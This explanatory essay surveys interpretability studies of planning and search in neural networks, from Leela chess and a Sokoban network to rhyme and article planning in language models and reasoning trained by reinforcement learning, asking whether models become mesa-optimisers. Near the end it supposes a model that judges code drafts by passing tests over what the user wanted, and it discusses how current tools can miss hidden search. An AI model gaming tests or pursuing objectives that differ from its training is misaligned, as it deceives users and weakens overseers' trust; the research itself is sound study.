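*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the internals of Leela's policy network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in one forward pass. The researchers picked 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a smaller, weaker version of Leela did not.

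In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. (The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move.) If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its decision to move the knight. The researchers tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on a slightly altered position in which the winning move looked worse, then copied its activations for a single square into a run on the original position.

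Copying the third move's destination square at layer 10 had an average effect large enough to reduce the probability of the right move from 50% to about 13%. Copying the most influential unrelated square would reduce it only to about 37%.

The researchers also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Removing the single attention weight that links the two squares did far more damage than removing all 4,095 of the head's other weights. Other heads follow the legal moves of particular pieces. In the rook puzzle, blocking the heads for rooks would hide what the rook could do from h4. Blocking heads in this way had a large effect in 60% of the puzzles where the researchers tried it.

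Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a small program that reads a network's activations, to predict the third move. It was right 92% of the time, while a probe on an untrained network reached only 15% when predicting the move's destination. Together, these tests are strong evidence of look-ahead. But the researchers followed only one line of play in each puzzle. They say they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

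The smaller Leela failed on the chosen puzzles, so look-ahead may be part of what the larger one gained. That would go against the commenter's other prediction, that internal search would disappear as a network grew. But the evidence is weak because the analysis covers only the larger network. The smaller one may also look ahead, but less accurately.

### Comparing lines of play

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied 609 puzzles in which the same network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the destination square of either first move made the network favour the other. Disrupting the third move of one line often had the same effect, which is some evidence that the network compares where the two lines lead.

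Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and faint traces of the seventh. The layer-12 head responded to the same pattern of squares whether it occurred early or late in a line, which suggests a reusable mechanism. Different heads mattered in positions that led to checkmate than in positions that did not. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

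In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a newer Leela network, BT4. They broke its activity down into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "an opposing rook defends this square". In one position, White could checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, and the network gave this move a probability of 28.8%. When the researchers changed a feature so that a rook appeared to defend h7, the probability fell to 9.3%.

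They then compared the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. The overlap averaged 7%, or about 13 shared features, and fell to 1.6% in positions where the network strongly preferred one move. Features also affected other features behind the same move much more than features behind the rival move. The network therefore seems to evaluate candidate moves in parallel and largely separately, and to compare them only when it turns their scores into probabilities.

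This looks more like search than following a single line does, but heuristics could produce the same separation. Leela computes each move's score from its representations of the squares where the move starts and ends, so moves between different squares would tend to rely on different features even without search. Moves that started from the same square had the highest overlap, 13.7%.

The best evidence on whether Leela has an internal objective comes from its mistakes. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues and worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. About 46% of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead still worked as before, but the later layers overrode it.

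The network usually replaced a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet, safe one. The researchers suspected a learned preference for safety, so they adjusted the activations after layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost answers. The preference probably works well in ordinary games, where a sacrifice is usually a mistake.

Leela also has an output that predicts who will win. When the researchers applied it to the positions after each move, it rated the right move higher than the one the network had chosen in 97% of these cases, and a player that chose moves by this estimate would have solved nearly all of them. In a single pass, however, the network is not given the resulting positions, so the estimate may not have been available when it chose. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that generates Leela's training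 targets, and on average it put 93% of the weight on the right move.

The network can therefore depart from its training objective without having a mesa-objective of its own. Its look-ahead competes with learned habits, and none of the chess studies has found a single stored criterion that determines which prevails. The studies provide strong evidence of look-ahead, moderate evidence that the network compares moves, and hardly any evidence of an internal objective.

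The same experiment gives some idea of what depth contributes. Moves read out after layer 11 had a rating of 1117, and the next three layers raised it to 1356, 1670 and 2268. But the intermediate layers were never trained to choose a move, so a network stopped early probably looks weaker than one built with fewer layers. Look-ahead also may not account for most of the extra strength.

### How a Sokoban network forms plans

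In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on the game in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) and came close to testing the capacity argument in practice. They chose networks "capable of representing a very rich class of functions" and relied on ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, to produce planning.

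Their best-known design is a three-layer recurrent network. It runs all three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next move. Its activations form 96 maps of the grid, called channels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that the network's activations predict its actions about 50 steps in advance. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues identified a plan that controls the network's behaviour, and suggested that the network searches both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

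Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. Some channels stand for a direction of movement. If a "right" channel is active at a square, the network plans to push a box to the right when it gets there. A plan forms as follows:

- The network activates a few squares next to each box and each target.
- Small sets of weights, called kernels, extend these fragments across the grid, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They continue in a straight line more readily than they turn.
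- Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, which lets an alternative take over.
- Where two directions compete at the same square, the more active one suppresses the other.

In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both plans appeared at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both plans stayed active.

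The researchers also erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step. Doing this to the 59 channels that hold paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 of the path channels, chosen at random, still cut it by 41.3%. In another test, the researchers made the kernels that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. The network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, could then solve a 40-by-40 level.

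Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser that acts as an agent, and that its learned values differ from its reward. The game deducts 0.1 points for each step, so a shorter path earns a higher score. But the activations along a path do not measure its length. The network usually takes the shorter path only because that path's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose a longer one.

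This is the strongest case for a mesa-optimiser among these experiments. The network generates alternative plans, removes those that fail and chooses among the rest. Its preference for getting boxes onto targets also persists from level to level, unlike a goal that comes from a prompt. The evidence for an explicitly represented objective is less convincing, because the same activations serve as both the plan and its score, and the preference for short paths exists only in the timing of the process. It would be hard to replace the objective without disrupting the search. The network only partly meets a definition of mesa-optimiser that requires a separate, stored criterion.

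The results held in four more networks trained from different random starting points, but these networks all had the same design. The results show that a small network can learn to plan, but not whether a larger one would be more likely to.

### Why recurrence matters

The Sokoban network plans better when it has more time to compute. Showing it the first position ten times before letting it move, which allows 90 layers of computation in sequence instead of nine, raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%. The network also often walks in circles at the start of a level, which changes nothing important on the board but gives its plan time to develop. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that training encourages this.

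Leela cannot gain time in this way, because it always has 15 layers, however difficult the position. The Sokoban network also reuses its parameters, as a looped transformer does. Once training has produced kernels that extend a path by one square, the network can apply them at every square and on every repetition.

The Sokoban network has two further advantages. Its kernels connect neighbouring squares from the start, whereas a language model would have to learn the layout of the grid from text. It also keeps an unfinished plan from one move to the next. The version of Leela in the look-ahead studies receives only the current position as input, so it starts over at each move.

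The Sokoban findings therefore apply most directly to transformers that repeat their layers or write out their reasoning. Saparov and colleagues suggest looped transformers as one possible remedy for their networks' failures on larger graphs, but they did not test them.

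## Observations of planning inside language models of different sizes

Ordinary text has no board or legal moves, so researchers looking for planning in language models usually start with a simpler test than a game. They check whether a model chooses a word before it writes the words that lead up to it, as a person does when writing a rhyme. Two studies from 2026 compare models of different sizes on such tasks and provide the most direct evidence so far on whether larger models trained on broad text plan more.

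### When a later word shapes an earlier one

Hanna and Ameisen set a demanding standard for what they call latent planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word, and not merely as the very next token.
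- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

Suppose a model is given "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the model meets the forward condition. It probably doesn't meet the backward one, because it can easily predict the next word, "is", without that representation.

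Many earlier studies showed only that a probe could predict a model's later words from its activations, which is weaker evidence of planning than showing that those activations control the words. A probe could also predict the distant outputs of a model that just writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which takes no planning. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to add a sentence introducing an animal to a story, and in some models a probe could predict the animal fairly well before the sentence began. The researchers then replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models usually switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, so the information the probe used mostly wasn't controlling the choice.

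### Writing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's main test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should complete with "an accountant". The model can choose the right article only if it already has some information about the noun. The researchers wrote 458 such descriptions, 353 of which call for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always writes "a" therefore gets the article right 77% of the time without planning.

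A second task involves simple subtraction. If there were five dogs and four went away, the model should write that there "is" one, and it needs the number that follows the verb to choose between "is" and "are". The table shows how the Qwen3 models did on the less common answer in each task.

| Parameters | Writes "an" when correct | Writes "is" when correct | Active features for the planned noun in "an" sentences |
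|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Rarely or never | Very few |
| 4 billion | Sometimes | Slightly less often than chance | Many when right, far fewer when wrong |
| 8 billion | More often | Always | Many when right, far fewer when wrong |
| 14 billion | Over 80% of the time | Always | Many in both cases |

The small models could subtract, but they did not use the answer to choose the verb. When the researchers supplied the verb, even the smallest model gave the right number, whether the verb was right or wrong. When small models generated the verb themselves, they produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

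The researchers used transcoders to find out what the models were doing internally. A transcoder is an extra network trained to reproduce the output of one MLP block using a large set of features (163,840 here), only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. They can then trace how much each active feature raises the others and the final output.

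In Qwen3-14B, the description of the job activates features for accounting and accountants. Those features activate others that promote the word "accountant", which in turn activate features that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made the model less likely to write "an" in sentences it had got right. Multiplying the same features by five made "an" much more likely in sentences the model had got wrong, and this worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models too. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. None of these changes had much effect on sentences that call for "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

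A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" features promote "an" directly because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing all the other features, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly, and most of the effect disappeared. The model could also be treating "an accountant" as a single long word, but this seems much less likely for "is 1 dog left".

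These tests are good evidence of backward planning over a very short distance. They also suggest that the ability develops gradually with model size, since mid-sized models have the mechanism but often fail to activate it. The ability doesn't extend to every similar task. In Spanish, where the article depends on the gender of the noun, no model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the sentences that needed it, and the researchers found few planning features. Results were better in a small test of ten Chinese sentences, where replacing the planning features changed the measure word (the word between a number and a noun) to the expected one in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models.

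### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets require a model to plan further ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. The model wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before the model wrote any of the second line.

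The researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the model's prediction for the last word, but only when they did it at the newline. Hanna and Ameisen note that such changes also altered the words leading up to the rhyme. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore appears to meet both conditions. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or its plan may not have shown up in the researchers' set of features.

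Qwen3 models mostly seem to find a rhyme near the end of the second line rather than plan it at the start. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines of couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced a rhyme about 60% of the time. The larger models show little sign of a plan when they begin the second line. Near its end, features that detect the approaching line break cause attention to retrieve the sound from the end of the first line. For example, if the first line ended in "stayed", features for "-ayed" become active and eventually produce a word such as "laid".

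To test whether these models also plan, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect, since they often failed to rhyme even without the intervention.

Backward planning was harder to find. The researchers removed the last word from the line a model had written under this steering and from its original line. If the model had written the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have found that line easier to complete with the rhyme than the original. It did about equally well with both lines. Steering had changed the wording but had not made the new ending fit better. The test might miss some planning, because many lines of verse can end in several ways with little preparation.

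The models showed some signs of planning a few words ahead. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" became active early enough to influence the phrase "in the night". The researchers activated such features while the models were continuing simple children's stories. The larger models were more likely to build a suitable phrase around the word, such as "a recurring dream". But even for the largest, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had wording adapted to fit it.

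### Information that a model has but doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied couplets in 14 models from three families: Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion) and Meta's Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the newline, and compared these with probes at the first word of the second line.

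The newline probes had a larger advantage in larger models. In Gemma 3, it grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In the other two families, it was clearly above zero only in the largest models. But on ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

The researchers then tested whether the models used this information. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one to the other while the model wrote. The table shows how often copying the activations from every layer at one position switched the rhyme.

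| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the newline for the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, control over the rhyme passed from the last word to the newline. Copying the newline activations at a single layer switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. Five attention heads accounted for most of this effect, and copying the outputs of MLP blocks at the newline had no effect.

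Neither parameter count nor depth explains why this model is different. Llama 3.1 70B has more than twice as many parameters, 80 layers and a greater width, but does not use the information at its newline. Something else about the architecture or training must matter, but Ma and Rui do not know what. Their result also shows that probes can be a misleading measure of planning, because judging by probes alone, planning would seem to grow with size in all three families.

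The patching results are based on only five pairs of lines, and the best single-layer effect in Gemma 3 27B ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The results also don't prove that the other models don't plan. A model could form its plan at the rhyme word itself, and Ma and Rui report that an earlier study found planning there in most open models of up to 30 billion parameters. Copying activations at that word can't show whether a model plans there, because it would also change the rhyme if the model only looked back at the word later. Ma and Rui measured only which rhyme each model used, not whether the rest of the line prepared for it, so their evidence for Gemma 3 27B concerns only forward planning.

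### Many small planning abilities

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning in Qwen3 models is "piecemeal". The models have separate circuits for separate tasks, but the circuits often share a pattern in which features for the planned word activate features that prepare for it. Models first learn to plan where planning is simple, common and useful for prediction. A small model may learn to match an article to its noun but not to prepare for a rhyme, because it lacks the capacity for both and matching articles reduces its loss more.

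The researchers suggest that backward planning is hard to learn, since a model needs both a representation of the later word and a way to use it in each kind of context. Training might therefore produce it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce the loss. Next-word prediction may also reduce the pressure to plan. If a model would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies the correct "an" before the model has to predict the noun, so the mistake does not affect later predictions. Training a model on its own outputs could create more pressure to plan.

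Larger Qwen3 models contain more circuits that look ahead, which gives the capacity argument some support. But Qwen3-14B has only four more layers than Qwen3-8B, so extra serial depth probably doesn't explain much of the difference between them. Room for more specialised circuits seems a likelier explanation. If so, larger models learn more rules, each suited to a particular kind of phrase, and this growth could continue for a long time without producing a general planning procedure.

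Models of the same size can also differ on these tasks because of their training. Hanna and Ameisen compared each Qwen3 model with its base version, which has not been trained to follow instructions. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the base models were slightly better at writing "an". But only the instruction-trained models learned to write "is" reliably, even though the base models could do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen think this is because instruction training data includes a lot of mathematics. Comparing models of different sizes can therefore be misleading if their training also differed.

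### Arithmetic without a general procedure

Arithmetic has short, general algorithms that schoolchildren can learn. If larger models tended to replace collections of rules with general procedures, arithmetic would be a natural place to see it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, answer problems such as 226 − 68 in a single forward pass.

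"Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics" found that individual neurons in the MLP blocks respond to simple patterns in the numbers and make certain answers slightly more likely. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. If a second neuron made answers ending in 8 more likely, and a third did the same for answers between 140 and 160, only 158 would get a boost from all three. The model would then answer 158, although no neuron had carried out the subtraction.

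In Llama 3 8B, the parts of the network the researchers identified accounted for 96% of its performance on these problems. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the answers right. The researchers could classify 91% of these neurons as one or more types of heuristic. They also studied a model at different stages of training and found that such heuristics were the main source of its accuracy from early on. They saw no sign that it had first learned another method and abandoned it.

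The 70-billion-parameter model, almost nine times as large, gave similar results. This counts against the idea that extra capacity by itself leads a model to a general algorithm. But the problems were small. For Llama 3 8B, for example, the numbers and answers went no higher than 1,000, so each operation has only about a million possible pairs, which overlapping rules can cover well. The models also had to answer without writing out any steps. Later work on Claude is consistent with these results. According to *Language model mysteries revealed*, a short summary of Anthropic's 2025 research, the model uses parallel processing paths for mental arithmetic.

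A model that relies on heuristics can still take several steps in one pass. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated features for Texas, then combined them with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin alongside these two steps. Real models seem to mix short chains of reasoning with stored shortcuts, much as *Clarifying mesa optimization* predicted.

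### Why a planned word is not yet a search

The accountant circuit doesn't appear to compare candidate words, which a mesa-optimiser in the strict sense would do. The job description leads to a noun, and the noun leads to its article. "A bookkeeper" would also complete the sentence, but nothing in the circuit shows the model comparing both words by some criterion and choosing the better one. A stored list of job descriptions with their nouns and articles could produce the same behaviour.

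The model comes closer to search when it represents both "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings for a line. The experiments show that these candidates affect the line, but not how the model chooses between them. To show search, researchers would need evidence that the model estimates how good a line each word would lead to and chooses on that basis. The choice might instead depend only on the word "carrot" in the first line activating "rabbit" more strongly than "habit". Competing scores for the two words would not be enough evidence either, because every language model scores all the tokens in its vocabulary before it writes one.

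There is even less evidence of a lasting objective. The need to rhyme comes from the prompt and disappears when the prompt changes, like the targets in the regression experiments. Researchers could look for a mesa-objective by trying to change only the model's criterion for choosing among candidates. If changing one representation made a model choose gloomier endings in every poem, without changing which endings it considered, that would be much better evidence than anything found so far.

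Newer models seem to have a place where they could hold candidates to compare. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a small set of internal representations that models can report on and use for reasoning that doesn't appear in the output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls this set the J-space and explains that each pattern in it is linked to a particular word. The J-space emerged during training without anyone designing it. A word in it could be part of a plan, an intermediate result or just the current topic, so finding several words there would not show that the model was comparing them.

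### What current tools can miss

A large language model could contain a search that nobody has found. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, has shifted towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind in 2025.

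Such tools are increasingly needed because newer models do more of their reasoning internally. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Most of the planning studies described here are of much smaller models. Hanna and Ameisen studied circuits in models with up to 14 billion parameters, and they believed theirs was the largest study of its kind on open models.

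Researchers often learn little even from models they can examine. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their method and Hanna and Ameisen's both treat the model's attention patterns as fixed, so they can show what information attention moves but not why the model attends to particular positions. This could be a serious gap when looking for search, since attention did the merging in the graph networks, carried information back from future moves in chess, and moved control of the rhyme to the newline in Gemma 3 27B.

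Interpretability methods can also find things that aren't there. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that probes, learned features and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics detected apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The planning studies reduce this risk with controls, such as altering random features or copying activations from an unrelated sentence. A claim to have found an optimiser would need similar checks.

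Some researchers are more optimistic about the tools. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, when each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis based on preliminary checks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

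If these results hold up, researchers may be able to examine models without first training transcoders. But they could know what each neuron responds to and still not know what thousands of them do together. Shone and Dunlap found that a single fact is usually spread over many neurons, and a search procedure could be spread over many more.

For now, failing to find an optimiser in a frontier model is only weak evidence that it doesn't contain one. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that a model contains a search procedure, and an investigation would detect an existing one 25% of the time, with no false alarms. If the investigation finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 43%. With tools that would detect an existing one 90% of the time, it would fall to about 9%.

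## Search and coherence in models that reason in writing

Many current models write long reasoning before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Both practices affect the 2019 argument, because writing gives a transformer more sequential steps of computation and rewarding outcomes changes how much a model gains by searching.

### Why next-token training gives little reason to plan

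During pretraining, a model predicts each token of an existing text from the correct tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. As in the "accountant" example, a bad early prediction doesn't make the model's later predictions worse.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed that training a network to predict each token from the correct preceding tokens can stop it from learning to plan. They used graphs in which several arms lead away from a start node, and the network had to write out the path to a goal at the end of one arm. Suppose there are two arms, one running through nodes 7, 3, 12 and 40 and the other through 7, 8, 25 and 19, and the goal is 19. The correct answer is 7, 8, 25, 19. Only the choice between 3 and 8 requires looking ahead, because once the network can see the 8, it can find 25 by looking up the link that starts at 8.

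The networks quickly learned the lookup, which removed most of the training signal. Only the first choice was left to learn, and getting it right takes a chain of lookups back from the goal. If any lookup is wrong, the result is probably no better than a guess, so the networks can't learn the chain gradually. With five possible operations at each of five steps, only one of 3,125 combinations would work.

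After training on 200,000 examples, the networks fitted their training data perfectly but chose an arm at random on new graphs, so with five arms they were right about 20% of the time. When the researchers supplied the first node of a random arm, the networks almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. A small transformer, the larger pretrained GPT-2 and a recurrent network called Mamba all failed in the same way, because the problem was the training signal rather than a lack of size or recurrence.

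The same networks could learn the task when the researchers asked for the path in reverse, where each step back from the goal is a single lookup. In another version, the researchers hid the correct earlier nodes during training. This was usually too hard to learn, but the networks succeeded on some easier graphs, where accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal.

Next-token training doesn't always fail like this. Brinkmann and colleagues' six-layer network learned to trace a path back through a tree. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) points out that finding a path through a star takes only one real decision, at the first step. A tree takes several, and the later ones need less lookahead, so a network can probably learn those first and build on them.

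Changing the training objective can also help. The 2026 paper studies training on several future tokens at once, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes another objective, with which models solved close to 100% of the star graphs. The 2025 paper also reports that some methods for predicting several tokens made next-token prediction considerably worse, so language models trained with them could plan better but predict text less well.

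### What changes when a model trains on its own attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the whole answer itself. If it starts down the wrong arm, its lookups take it to the wrong end and it gets no reward. The first step now affects everything that follows, so training once again rewards planning.

But a reward doesn't make the right choice easier to find. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that the simplest form of policy gradient, the usual reinforcement learning method for language models, has the same loss as supervised training on the model's own successful attempts. In the star graph, each successful attempt is the correct path, which the network already had in its training data. A network that must answer immediately would therefore probably stay at 20% accuracy.

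A model that writes before answering can find a path by starting at the goal, writing the links backwards one at a time, and then copying them out in the right order. Outcome training can reward this method without anyone demonstrating it, but only if the model sometimes tries it.

Wang and colleagues' experiments also show that a model can plan better without searching when it runs. They trained a one-layer transformer on paths through a single graph of 100 nodes. With supervised training, the best solution is to copy the frequencies in the data. For example, if the training paths to node 9 went from node 4 to node 5 three times and from node 4 to node 6 once, the model should choose node 5 with 75% probability. For combinations of target and current node that never appeared in the data, the model can give any answer.

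Reinforcement learning did better because the model discovered correct paths that were missing from the original data. The analysis assumes that each choice depends only on the current node and the target, and the trained networks roughly matched this assumption. The exploration happened during training, and the parameters stored what it found. This is closer to Millidge's amortised optimisation than to a mesa-optimiser, even though the training method rewarded successful plans.

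The two kinds of training are becoming less distinct. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a model writes out its reasoning before predicting the next token of ordinary text, and is rewarded if the prediction is right. Its reasoning can include brainstorming, criticising its own ideas and correcting them. Training on broad text can therefore give a model practice at written search as well as at immediate prediction.

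### Creating search or bringing it out

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does at least occasionally. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) uses a theoretical example to show how it can make a rare behaviour common. The task is to multiply a long list of numbers, each 1 or −1. This is hard to learn as a single step but easy if the model writes down the running product. The training data contains a few worked solutions and many answers without working.

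Suppose that after pretraining the model works through 10% of problems, always correctly, and guesses the rest, getting half of them right. Of every 100 attempts, 10 are correct worked solutions and 45 are lucky guesses. If developers retrain the model on its correct attempts only, the share of worked solutions rises to 10/55, or 18%. Further rounds raise it to 31%, 47% and 64%. The odds of working through a problem double with each round. If the model had never seen a worked solution and never wrote one by chance, the odds would stay at zero.

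How much real models improve also depends on their starting habits. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 9 = 24. They gave the same reinforcement learning to two models of about three billion parameters, one Qwen and one Llama. The Qwen model improved far more. It already tended to check its work and abandon failing approaches, while the Llama model rarely did. After some training on examples of these behaviours, the Llama model caught up, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. Since the two models were about the same size, parameter count does not explain the difference.

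Researchers disagree about whether this training adds any ability. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts succeeded. The trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made existing reasoning paths more likely and had not created new ones.

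A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. A base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. With one attempt per problem, average success rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 500 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A. Wang and colleagues found a possible cause of this loss. In their experiments, policy gradient made the model's outputs less varied, and variety kept falling after it reached perfect accuracy on its training problems. A penalty for moving too far from the original model preserved some variety but could reduce accuracy.

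Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, reached a different conclusion after training a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. The model solved some problems that the base model could not solve however many times it tried. Longer training could combine steps that the base model could already perform into sequences it would almost never produce.

The capacity argument depends only partly on whether training creates new search abilities or amplifies existing ones. A model that writes a successful search once in a thousand attempts is not a useful optimiser, and training that makes the search routine has selected it, even if the model could already do it occasionally. The answer does affect the role of size, because if training mostly amplifies existing habits, a larger base model could help by producing a greater variety of useful attempts.

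*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for its suggestion that reinforcement learning and scale have a multiplicative effect. Among Qwen3 models, accuracy rose more steeply with size when the models reasoned in writing than it did for the base and instruction-trained versions. However, the paper scored those versions without letting them write anything, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of writing.

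The evidence about backtracking is more mixed. Hägele and colleagues cite the finding by DeepSeek-R1's developers that backtracking and error correction emerged in the reasoning model during reinforcement learning. But they found no clear relation between how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait", a common sign that a model is reconsidering, and how consistent the models' errors were. They also cite Feng and colleagues (2025), who found that removing failed branches from the reasoning improved accuracy, so a model can backtrack without searching well.

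### Is written search a mesa-optimiser?

Some written reasoning looks like search in the strict sense. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) describes small transformers that learn to find the shortest path through a graph. They write down partial paths with their lengths and stop extending a path once they have found a shorter alternative, so the text contains the candidates, their scores and the comparison.

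If the network and its text count as one system, there is a good case for calling that system a mesa-optimiser. Training selected the parameters that produce the search, and the search takes place when the model runs. The 2019 definition doesn't require the search to fit inside one forward pass. Individual steps rely on heuristics, but this does little to weaken the case, because chess programs also use heuristics to judge positions.

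The argument against calling these models learned optimisers is that the objective may come from outside the model. In the path-finding task, the researchers defined the cost and wrote the search traces that the model imitated. In ordinary use, the goal usually comes from the prompt, as it did in the regression experiments. The written reasoning may also not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model could compute its answer in the first forward pass and then write alternatives that had no chance of being chosen. To test for this, researchers would have to change a candidate or its score in the text and see whether the answer changed accordingly.

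Written search therefore seems to meet the first half of the definition more clearly than anything yet found inside a language model's forward pass. It meets the second half only if the model keeps judging candidates by the same standard from task to task. For example, developers might reward a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. The model could learn to judge every draft by whether it would pass, even when the user wanted a program that worked in cases the tests missed. If it used this standard to choose between drafts across many prompts, it would have something much closer to a mesa-objective.

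The path-finding models also learned better from traces that explored the network one branch at a time, with wasted steps, than from traces with none. They were more confident about each next token in the wasteful traces too. Next-token training seems to favour search procedures whose next step is easy to predict, and these may not be the most efficient.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

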